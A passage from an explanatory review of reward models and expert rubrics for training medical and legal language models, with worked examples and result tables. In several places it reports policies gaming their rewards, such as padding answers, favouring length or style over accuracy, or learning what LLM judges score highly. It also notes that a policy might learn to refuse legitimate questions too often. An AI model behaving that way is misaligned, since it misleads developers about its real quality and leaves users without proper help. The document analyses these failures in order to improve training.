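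For helpfulness, annotators compared answers to tens of thousands of questions from real users. They also labelled new answers during reinforcement learning, because the policy had an incentive to pad its answers. Using a combination of these and other rewards, GRPO produced a policy that scored 2.40 out of 3 for honesty, compared with 2.16 for DPO and 2.24 for the general model DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the honesty reward model. They also don't say what share of its labels came from people, so it is hard to judge how much human labelling the loop saved.

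### A separate score for each medical standard

*LexReward* used a separate reward model for each dimension. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), Jin, Li and colleagues instead trained one medical reward model, using a method they call MR-RML. The model reads a description of a dimension, such as medication safety, and scores the answer on that dimension alone.

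Medical experts helped define and validate the standards. A language model then wrote the questions and the detailed criteria for each. Good answers came from a language model with access to clinical guidelines, and medium ones from a general medical model. The researchers made poor answers by introducing faults, such as a wrong dose. An LLM judge scored all the answers, and for each dimension the researchers selected a good, a medium and a poor one.

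The reward model represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. The question and the dimension's description together define a direction. Training pushes better answers further along the line in that direction and closer to it. Suppose the line is the horizontal axis, with the good answer at (3, 1), the medium one at (2, 1.5) and the poor one at (1, 2). At each step from good to poor, the position along the line falls by 1 and the distance from it rises by 0.5, as intended. A Bradley-Terry loss applies to each of these differences and is 0.31 for each difference of 1 and 0.47 for each difference of 0.5. The total loss is a weighted average of the sum for position and the sum for distance.

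After fine-tuning and GRPO with this reward, Qwen3-32B scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hardest questions, improvements of 45% and 85%. Because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, it is a better external check than a test with model-written labels, but the scores reflect the whole training process rather than the reward model alone. Jin and colleagues say that their geometric method clearly beats an ordinary reward model, but they give no figures and do not test the reward model against physicians' choices. They also say that the method cuts expert labour by more than 90%, but they do not report hours.

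During reinforcement learning, the researchers add up the scores for all the dimensions, so warmth and good organisation can still make up for a dangerous dose.

### When the expert's answer always wins

An even cheaper way to make preference pairs is to treat an expert's existing reference answer as preferred and a model's answer as rejected, since nobody has to compare them. However, the two answers usually differ in style as well as correctness, and a reward model may learn only the style.

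*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies preference optimization in models that answer questions about medical images. In one example, the question is whether a chest X-ray shows consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The reference answer is "No", but the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B wrote four sentences describing consolidation in both lungs. If these two answers form a training pair, the preferred one is both correct and much shorter, so a model could learn to favour short answers, which is far easier than learning to read an X-ray.

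When researchers used DPO to train a model on pairs that marked a reference answer as better than the model's own, it got better at ranking the reference higher. Its answers also shrank to about the length of the references, but their medical accuracy did not improve. A scalar reward model trained on these pairs could also learn to favor that length instead of medical accuracy, because it shares DPO's Bradley-Terry loss.

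To fix this, the researchers make both answers from the model's own text and take only the medical facts, not the style, from the expert's reference. If the model's answer is wrong, a language model replaces only the mistaken phrase with the correct finding, and the edited version becomes the preferred answer. If the model's answer is right, the language model inserts a plausible error, and the edited version becomes the rejected answer. In X-ray reports, the language model may change at most two or three words per sentence.

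The researchers compared three ways of making pairs, all with the same training loss. The figures are percentages of correct answers on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about medical images.

| How the pairs were made | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference preferred to the model's own answer | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Both answers in the reference's short style | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Both answers in the model's own style | 63.6 | 58.1 |

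Giving both answers the same style helped on both tests, but the model's own style worked best only on SLAKE. On VQA-RAD, it gained just 0.7 points over mismatched pairs. The researchers attribute this to VQA-RAD's short answers, which leave less room for styles to differ, but that doesn't explain why putting both answers in the reference's style still gained 3.8 points. The safest conclusion is that the two answers should match in style, whichever style is used.

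Even when the two answers match in style, most of their words are irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore developed a loss that rewards only the words that differ between the answers. They compared how this method, ordinary DPO and a third method distributed reward across the words of the same correct X-ray reports. Of the three, their method gave the medical words the highest reward in 59% of reports and DPO did so in 14%, compared with 33% expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview made the edits, so an editing mistake could put a false finding in the preferred answer.

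With several of the datasets above, a reward model may learn to recognise where an answer came from instead of judging its quality. In MR-RML, good, medium and poor answers came from different sources. In PsyCoPref, some of the 20 models wrote preferred replies much more often than others, and their habits of phrasing could have helped the reward model reach 97.8%. The counselling benchmark from Zhou and colleagues always labels the original counsellor's reply as better than a model's, so it would be risky to train on. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports that differences in length can also mislead a legal reward model.

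*LexReward* avoids the most obvious form of the problem because the same five models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers, and no court text appeared in the training pairs. But one of the five could have written most of the high-scoring answers. A developer can check for this by counting how often each model's answers win, and can counter it by adding pairs in which both answers come from the same model.

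## Expert rubrics as the reward

A rubric reward needs no preference pairs, but it depends heavily on who writes the criteria. Several groups in medicine have trained policies that score much higher with physicians doing only a small fraction of the work, but hardly anyone has tried this in law.

### From criteria to a policy update

Suppose a parent asks what to do about their baby's fever. A rubric for this question might have five criteria: advise urgent care (5 points), ask the baby's age (4), and give advice on fluids, using a thermometer and keeping the baby comfortable (2 each). Age matters because a fever in a newborn can be the only sign of a serious infection, while an older baby with the same temperature may be fine at home.

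The policy writes an answer, and the judge gives each criterion a verdict of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the points that the answer earns:

reward = (w_1 × s_1 + … + w_K × s_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K),

where w_k is the number of points for criterion k and s_k is the verdict. Dividing by the total positive points, as HealthBench does, makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. An answer that advises urgent care and asks the age, but does nothing else, scores 9/15, or 0.60.

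For four possible answers, the last column below gives the reward after GRPO adjusts it for the group's average and spread.

| What the answer contains | Points | Reward | Push on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and age | 9 | 0.60 | +0.63 |
| Everything except urgent care | 10 | 0.67 | +1.26 |
| Urgent care and fluids | 7 | 0.47 | −0.63 |
| Fluids, thermometer and comfort | 6 | 0.40 | −1.26 |

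Training pushes the model most strongly towards the answer that never tells the parent to get help. The first answer would score higher if the rubric gave more than 6 points for urgent care, but whoever writes the rubric has to foresee the problem.

Another remedy is to let some criteria depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit for a criterion when the answer fails a prerequisite. The criterion keeps 60% of its value if the dependency is weak and 20% if it is strong. If urgent care were a strong prerequisite for the home-care advice, the second answer would earn 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 points, or 0.35, well below the first answer's 0.60. On 500 HealthBench questions, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for one trained on the plain weighted sum. Giving dependent criteria no credit after a failed prerequisite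 led to a score of only 54.6, perhaps because one mistaken verdict could then remove deserved credit.

### Criteria drafted from reference answers

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had GPT-4o write criteria for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer to each question in place of an expert's guidance. One question gives a patient's weight and blood results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he needs in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric therefore gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial. Because the rubric is based on the reference answer, it would have rewarded a wrong dose if the reference had contained one.

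The researchers turned these rubrics into rewards in two ways. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted share of criteria met. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. The single rating worked best. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with direct ratings from a judge that had no rubric. The drawback is that nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria.

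GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so part of the policy's improvement may come from learning what that model tends to score highly. Physicians did write the criteria used in the final test, though.

A second experiment shows how much of the benefit comes from the reference answers. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

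| Reward used in training | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics the model wrote with a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Experts could therefore write one good answer per question and leave the criteria to a model. A policy fine-tuned to imitate the expert answers scored only 20.4%, so the answers were more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy.

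The weights mattered less than the fever example might suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked model-written criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These scores are averages over 1,000 questions, so they can hide a few where the weights decide whether a dangerous answer wins.

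### What physicians' corrections added

Lyu and colleagues used physicians at several stages. Their 7,034 medical pairs came from public datasets in which users had already chosen one answer from each pair. Three physicians relabelled each pair. Their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.47, and they matched the users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. Since two physicians agreed on only about 70% of pairs, much of the mismatch with users may reflect disagreement among physicians.

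GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. A physician marked criteria that were wrong or unclear and named any that were missing. A second physician checked the changes, and the rubric went back for another round unless both approved it. About 75% of rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

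In all, 111 physicians took part. The 632 hours of this work cost about $15,200 in total. That figure does not appear to include the next step, in which physicians helped condense the rubrics into 119 reusable principles, so the full cost was probably higher.

The principles are organised by how urgent the situation is, what kind of uncertainty it involves, whether the user is a professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wants done. The parent's question about the feverish baby might be classified as possibly urgent, asked by a user without medical training, and uncertain in a way that a follow-up question could reduce. One principle for possibly urgent cases is to explain the potential seriousness calmly, list the next steps in order and specify when and where to get care. GPT-5.1 classifies a new question, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into criteria,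 so no physician needs to see the question.

Lyu and colleagues used each kind of rubric to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The first two score columns cover HealthBench and its hardest questions, and the last two cover parts of LLMEval-Med, another medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Hardest questions | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
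| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On the hardest questions, training on the uncorrected drafts gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 for the corrected rubrics. The corrections added more on HealthBench as a whole (4.1 points) and on reasoning. On safety and ethics, the policy trained on corrected rubrics scored lower than the one trained on drafts. The drafts also used the physicians' choices between answers, so the experiment can't show how well GPT-5.1 would have done without physicians.

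The principles performed about as well as the corrected rubrics on the same questions and could be applied to more questions. With the larger set, Qwen3-30B-A3B's HealthBench score rose from 46.8 to 59.5, close to the 59.8 of OpenAI's older model o3. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computing, training once or twice on many questions worked better than training repeatedly on a few.

Training on the larger set also affected non-medical tasks, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's score on a general creative-writing test from 13.2 to 61.3. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to better attention to what users ask for, but the policy may also have picked up a style that LLM judges score highly. Their training judge, Qwen3-32B, matched GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench criteria 87.6% of the time, but they did not compare either judge's verdicts with those of physicians.

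### Doing without a physician for each question

With the 119 principles, a model still has to write criteria for every question. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses ready-made criteria instead. It starts with the physicians' criteria for one type of HealthBench conversation, where users ask for help with health data such as clinical notes or test results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts refined the groups into 29 general criteria. One is that an answer should not invent clinical information that the user did not report. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments, about 10%, and reached a kappa of 0.9.

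A language model rates how relevant each criterion is to a new question and keeps about 11 or 12. A response gains 1 point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses 1 for each listed fault it commits, and the reward is the average. The criteria are unweighted, so a response can lose as much for being long-winded as for inventing a test result.

Selecting the criteria was essential. With selected criteria, Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on held-out conversations, compared with 0.051 with all 29. The full list includes the instruction that an answer "should provide a combination therapy", which would be wrong for many patients. The selector's choices matched the physicians' rubrics 83% of the time, so it still selects some irrelevant criteria.

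Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question gave a score of 0.321, slightly below the 0.345 from the general criteria. The whole dataset has only 477 conversations, so the difference could be due to chance. The general criteria also came from the same kind of rubric as the test, which should have raised their score. They also did best of the rewards compared on a separate Chinese medical test with different tasks and criteria, which is better evidence. But Yang and colleagues also put the selected criteria in the policy's prompt, which helps even without training. Doing this with GPT-5 raised its score for awareness of context from 0.23 to 0.50, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward.

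*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2026) uses agreement among models, instead of a physician, to choose rubric criteria. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question, using a reference answer if one exists. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups the rest by meaning. Each rubric keeps only criteria that all three models proposed, up to ten, and adds two general checks on accuracy and appropriateness.

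They also changed the scoring so that the judge gives 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. For example, with three criteria of equal weight, one answer might get two right and make a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and leaves out the rest. With yes-or-no verdicts, the answers would score 0.67 and 0.33. With the penalty, both score 0.33, so the policy no longer gains by guessing. When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, a judge breaks the tie by comparing them in pairs, and a preference counts only if it stays the same when the order of the two answers is swapped.

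| Training of Qwen3-4B | Score on HealthBench's hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Criteria from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Criteria that three models agreed on | 32.7 |
| The same criteria, with a penalty for wrong content | 36.4 |
| The same, with comparisons to break ties | 39.0 |

The final score is higher than the 27.2 that Lyu and colleagues reached with a similar model, but this does not show that agreement among models is better than physicians' judgement. The two groups used different questions and scoring rules. Lyu and colleagues also usually stopped training after about 20 updates, while Zhu and colleagues made three passes through 5,166 questions.

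The improvement was also narrow. The average score across six medical tests rose by 5.8 points, and 5.4 of those points came from HealthBench's hardest questions. Scores on the other five tests, whose questions have set answers, changed little overall, though one fell from 76.4 to 71.8. The policy mainly learned to give answers that satisfy rubrics, which is useful if physicians' criteria describe good advice but adds little medical knowledge.

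Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, judged 99.3% of the criteria that models agreed on to be clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. The check covered only 17 questions and did not measure what the rubrics had left out. Requiring agreement could make omissions worse, because it would discard any vital warning that only one model proposed.

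### Why model-written rubrics can still fall short

In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,147 preference pairs, the main weakness of model-written rubrics is that they omit criteria. People wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Several language models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, or with the human one. GPT-5.1 picked the preferred answer 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. For most of the models tested, accuracy was about 27 points higher with the human rubric than with the model's own. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

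In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. A model-written fever rubric could have the same flaw if it checked the advice on fluids but didn't require the policy to ask the baby's age.

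This seems to conflict with the medical results, where policies trained on model-written rubrics did about as well as those trained on physicians' rubrics. Part of the explanation is that Gunjal and colleagues supplied reference answers and Lyu and colleagues supplied physicians' choices, while the models in *RubricBench* were given only the instruction. *RubricBench* also uses unusually hard pairs of answers, favouring those in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Its pairs cover chat, science, coding, general safety and following instructions, not medicine or law.

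*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written and expert rubrics more directly in expert fields. GPT-5.1 wrote and refined a rubric for each question, and the researchers ranked eight models' answers once with that rubric and once with an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.516 for law and finance and 0.388 for health. These correlations are modest, given that GPT-5.1 had an expert's reasoning or example answer for each question. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may reflect the judge's mistakes or the particular expert's choices, since two experts' rubrics would not match perfectly either.

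Even so, training Qwen3.5-9B on such rubrics raised its score under physicians' criteria by a relative 20.5%. A rubric can rank some answers badly and still help over thousands of updates, as long as its errors differ from one question to the next. Recurring errors, such as never asking for missing information, would not cancel out. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics. The evidence from *RubricBench* suggests that reviewers should spend more time looking for missing criteria than refining existing ones.

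### Rubric rewards in law

Very little of this evidence concerns law. The clearest training results come from Lv and colleagues, who included a legal test, PLawBench. Adjusting for dependencies between criteria raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 68.4 to 75.2 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 69.5 to 76.9, so one way of combining legal criteria worked better than another. Lv and colleagues report no scores for the untrained models alongside these, so we can't tell how much rubric training itself improved either model.

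*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) uses rubrics to train a system that predicts the charge, the applicable law and the prison sentence in criminal cases. The rubrics score the system's searches of statutes, precedents and guidelines, not its written advice. Suppose a defendant borrowed someone's phone and ran off with it. A search for the elements of fraud would miss the key issue of whether the victim meant to hand the phone over for good. A better search would include the victim's intent and the difference between theft and fraud.

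A language model derives the criteria by comparing searches that led to correct and incorrect predictions in the same case. After each round of training, it revises them using the policy's new attempts. This worked better than keeping the criteria fixed. The researchers studied how legal experts search, but lawyers did not write the rubrics. The method also needs a known judgment for every case, and a client asking for advice doesn't have one.

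Other legal rewards are less like question-specific rubrics. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a language model rates the legal validity of the policy's reasoning as 0, 1 or 2, using the same instructions for every question. Separate rules reward a correct final answer and the right format. *LexReward* mainly uses its legal criteria to create preference pairs. It cites an earlier reward for legal reasoning steps, but that reward covers only one task in criminal law.

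No study appears to have asked lawyers to compare answers from a policy trained on other lawyers' rubrics with answers from one trained on preferences. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* identified the better answer less often with rubrics than by direct comparison, so the medical results may not carry over to law. PRBench has lawyers' criteria for 500 legal tasks, which is enough for a first experiment.

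## Rewards tied to statutes, guidelines and reference answers

To write a rubric, someone has to decide what a good answer to each question contains. Often a profession has already written this down in a statute, a clinical guideline or a scoring formula. A reward can then be based on whether an answer agrees with that source, so experts don't have to judge each answer. Reference answers have already made LLM judges more accurate on Chinese legal questions and supplied the criteria for medical rubrics.

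### Answering from the law or declining to answer

Many legal AI systems search a collection of documents and have the policy answer from the passages they find. A good answer contains only claims that the passages support, and if the passages don't contain the answer, the policy should say so. General-purpose reward models can be very bad at rewarding this. On one general test, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-8B preferred a justified refusal to an unsupported answer in only 2% of pairs.

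*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* describes a way to make training pairs for this behaviour. The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a guide to criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question has a supporting passage and a reference answer. One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to its passage, the court may excuse someone who cannot consider the case impartially.

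The researchers made six versions of each question. Three include the supporting passage among nine irrelevant or merely related ones. The other three have ten such passages and nothing from the part of the guide that contains the answer. Four language models answered every version, which gave 2,400 answers, and the researchers compared every pair of answers to the same version. If the supporting passage was present, they applied four tests in order, and the first one on which the answers differed decided the winner:

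1. Answering: an attempt to answer beats a refusal.
2. Faithfulness: the passages support what the answer claims.
3. Correctness: the answer reaches the same conclusion as the reference.
4. Completeness: the answer includes the essential conditions and exceptions.

If the supporting passage was missing, a refusal ranked above any answer. So the answer "the court may excuse the juror but does not have to" ranks above a refusal only when the juror passage is present, even though the answer is correct law either way.

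The benchmark LRB consists of the 1,220 comparisons, out of 3,600, that had a winner. The first test decided 957 of them, while correctness decided only 56 and completeness 38. A reward model would therefore learn from LRB mostly when to answer, and much less about what makes a legal answer good. Faithfulness is also tested before correctness, so an answer that the passages fully support beats one with an unsupported detail, even if only the second answer reaches the right conclusion.

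A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, applied the tests, and lawyers did not validate its labels. When the researchers repeated the labelling with three other models, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. But much of that agreement is due to refusals being easy to recognise. On faithfulness, the four models' kappa was only 0.38, partly because they judged most answers fully supported.

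### Why short answers score higher

The researchers trained language models on these pairs with DPO and used the models themselves as reward models. An answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, which is a sum over its T tokens:

score = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_T.

Token probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative and each extra token lowers the total score. In LRB, a refusal averages about 11 tokens and a competing answer about 100. Suppose the log-probabilities average −1.0 per token for the refusal and −0.3 for the answer. The answer's tokens are more probable on average, but the refusal still scores higher, at −11 against −30. It would do so whether or not the supporting passage was there. That is wrong for the 610 pairs where the answer should beat a refusal, and right for the 347 where the refusal should win only because the refusal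 is shorter.

Dividing each score by the number of tokens gives −1.0 and −0.3, so the answer scores higher. The researchers used this per-token score on LRB. They also had a small model, Ministral-8B, rewrite the short answers to balance the lengths. It expanded justified refusals into two or three sentences that explain what is missing. Where a refusal was meant to be the worse response because the passage was available, it replaced the refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages.

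With that second change, the pair penalises answers that ignore the evidence instead of needless refusals. Refusals in the legal data are now almost always preferred, so a policy trained against this reward might learn to refuse too often. Only the general-purpose pairs that the researchers added still penalise needless refusals.

The table shows how often Ministral-8B picked the preferred answer in length-balanced legal pairs kept out of training.

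| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| 1,600 general pairs | 67.6% |
| 940 legal pairs, original lengths | 61.9% |
| 940 legal pairs, balanced lengths | 81.8% |
| General pairs and legal pairs, original lengths | 66.0% |
| General pairs and balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

The full gain is 25.6 points, but the same mix of pairs gained only 6.7 points at the original lengths, so about 19 points depend on balancing the lengths. Some of the gain may come from recognising a model's writing style, because in about half of the pairs in both the training and test data, Ministral-8B wrote the rejected answer and a different model wrote the preferred one.

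A test of 500 yes-or-no questions about US state housing law, each with the relevant statute, avoids this problem. Training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%, although the only law in its training data was Victorian criminal law. Before training, the model almost always chose "yes", so it got every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. Afterwards it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. If the mix of questions was the same, those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67% rather than 70.4%, so the true gain may be slightly smaller. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points from the same kind of training. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, which could easily be chance.

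The trained model still undervalued completeness. The researchers reviewed 40 of its mistakes on the general test, and in 55% of them the model had preferred a bare conclusion to an answer that added exceptions and qualifications. A client's case often depends on an exception, so this is a serious weakness in a legal reward model. The researchers did not test whether the reward models improve written advice.

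### Checking each step of medical reasoning

A reward can also use a source to check how a policy reached its answer. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step of the reasoning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a policy rewarded only for its final decision can learn a procedure that happens to work but would fail if the case changed.

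The main difficulty is labelling the steps. In a common automatic method, a language model continues the reasoning several times from each step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This can penalise a sound step that is followed by mistakes. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman with an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes and double vision. The model's first two steps correctly linked her symptoms to thyroid disease. A later step attributed her eye problems to overactive nerves, when the cause was a build-up of material in the eye sockets. The automatic method gave low scores to the two sound steps as well as the mistaken one.

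Yun and colleagues instead gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the correct answer and relevant passages from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references, and had it mark each reasoning step as right or wrong. In the thyroid case, it marked the first two steps right and the later one wrong, as medical experts did. Labelling the training data cost about $20. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the labels from the question, the passages and the reasoning, without the correct answer.

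The resulting reward model, Med-PRM, scores an answer by its weakest step. If four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90, the answer scores 0.20. Good steps therefore can't make up for a dangerous one, whereas they can in a weighted sum of rubric criteria.

Two medical students and a physician checked the labels by marking 180 steps from six questions. On the harder questions, Gemini's labels correlated with theirs at 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for the automatic method. Six questions is a small sample, but the difference is large.

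The researchers mainly used Med-PRM to choose among 64 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage correct on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. In the weighted vote, each option's total is the sum of the Med-PRM scores of the answers that gave that option.

| Policy | Average answer | Majority vote | Highest Med-PRM score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
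| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on answers Med-PRM scored highly | 67.2 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Meerkat-8B, a medical model | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

For Meerkat-8B, the weighted vote scored 13.7 points higher than the average answer, but an ordinary majority vote already scored 9.4 points higher. Llama's average accuracy fell slightly after fine-tuning on answers that Med-PRM scored highly. These results support using Med-PRM to select answers, but not yet to train a policy.

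*MedPRMBench* is a harder test of such reward models. Language models inserted errors into sound medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but also rejected many correct ones. It scored 56.1% on a measure that balances catching wrong steps with accepting correct ones, while GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, scored 75.4%. The paper describes the test as supplying only the question and the reasoning, so Med-PRM may have lacked the reference passages it was trained to use.

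A reward model trained on the benchmark's own data scored 86.6%. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Omissions are harder to catch because every remaining step may be true. If a policy recommends a suitable drug without checking for allergies, no sentence in its reasoning contradicts a guideline. Adding training examples with missing safety checks raised the share of these omissions caught by about 20 points, but also slightly increased false alarms. Using this reward model to weight votes raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points over a majority vote.

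### Following a guideline and reaching the right answer

Med-PRM checks each step against the passages a search finds. The later *FaithMed* (2026) scores how a policy frames its question, searches for evidence, appraises it and applies it to the case. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) reward a policy for following a guideline's sequence of decisions. They trained mainly on *MedGUIDE*, a set of questions made from 55 decision trees in US cancer guidelines.

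They found that following a guideline and answering correctly are separate skills. For example, a valid path through a guideline may end at a test or an eligibility rule when the question is about treatment. The table shows their results with Qwen3-14B. An LLM judge scored how well the reasoning followed the guideline.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
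| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and guideline paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, followed by GRPO with a process reward | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model the guideline paths raised adherence by 18 points but cost 14 points of accuracy. GUIDER avoids this trade-off by giving credit for the path only if the answer is correct:

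reward = correct × (1 + 0.2 × path score),

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct answer with a path score of 0.5 earns 1.1, a correct answer with a path score of 0 earns 1.0, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well it follows the guideline.

Two clinicians can also reach the same decision by different valid paths. GUIDER therefore compares the policy's path with four that the model generates, instead of with a single reference path. But it weights each generated path in proportion to how much of the reference path it covers, so a valid path that differs greatly from the reference still earns little reward. The comparison also measures shared words, so it can fail to match two phrases with the same clinical meaning.

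GUIDER, which was trained mainly on cancer guidelines, scored 82.5 on questions from those guidelines, compared with 70.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The training also helped on a separate set of realistic clinical questions, where it raised Qwen3-14B's score from 1.6 to 1.9 out of 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8.

### What a faulty reference teaches

All these methods assume that the reference is right. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on MedCalc-Bench, where a model calculates a medical score, such as the risk of hospital readmission, from a patient's notes. Researchers have used its labels to test and train models. To produce the labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes and a program applied the scoring formula.

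Either stage could introduce errors. In one case, GPT-4 appears to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score five times, with web search and a calculator but without the original label. They accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. Of the 1,047 test labels, 220 differed from the new value by more than 5%, and another 66 belonged to questions that Gemini judged unanswerable, so at least 27% of the labels were probably wrong. Physicians then calculated the scores for 50 cases where the old and new labels disagreed most. Their scores matched the new labels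 in 37 cases and the original labels in 10.

The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, the model answered 28% of the 50 physician-labelled cases correctly. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% on those cases, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

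The 13.5-point gap amounts to about seven cases, from a single training run for each set of labels. The researchers chose the cases for their disagreement, so the gap overstates the effect on a typical question. On 887 test questions the gap was 8.7 points, although the new labels also served as the answer key, which favoured the copy trained on them. The original labels still improved the model because most of them were right. But the model also learned from the wrong ones, and a developer who tested it on similarly faulty labels would have counted some of its mistakes as correct answers.

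Gemini's new labels also have weaknesses. Five runs of one model can all make the same mistake, and only one physician labelled each case. The method is still a practical use of scarce expert time, because physicians only had to examine a sample of the cases where two independent calculations disagreed.

### When the source does not settle the question

Some disagreements in MedCalc-Bench had no single right answer. One calculation converts a dose of the opioid methadone into an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, clinicians multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12. The current guidance uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. For 80 mg a day, the old rule gives 960 mg of morphine and the new one gives 376 mg. Some US states still publish the old rule, so a reward based on either rule would penalise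 an answer that is correct under the other.

Other notes covered several weeks of illness without saying whether the score should describe the patient on admission, at their worst or at discharge. A developer can reduce these problems by recording the date and place each question assumes, accepting more than one answer where guidelines conflict, and rewarding the policy for saying when a score can't be calculated. Someone also has to update the reference answers when the guidance changes, or further training will reinforce outdated advice.

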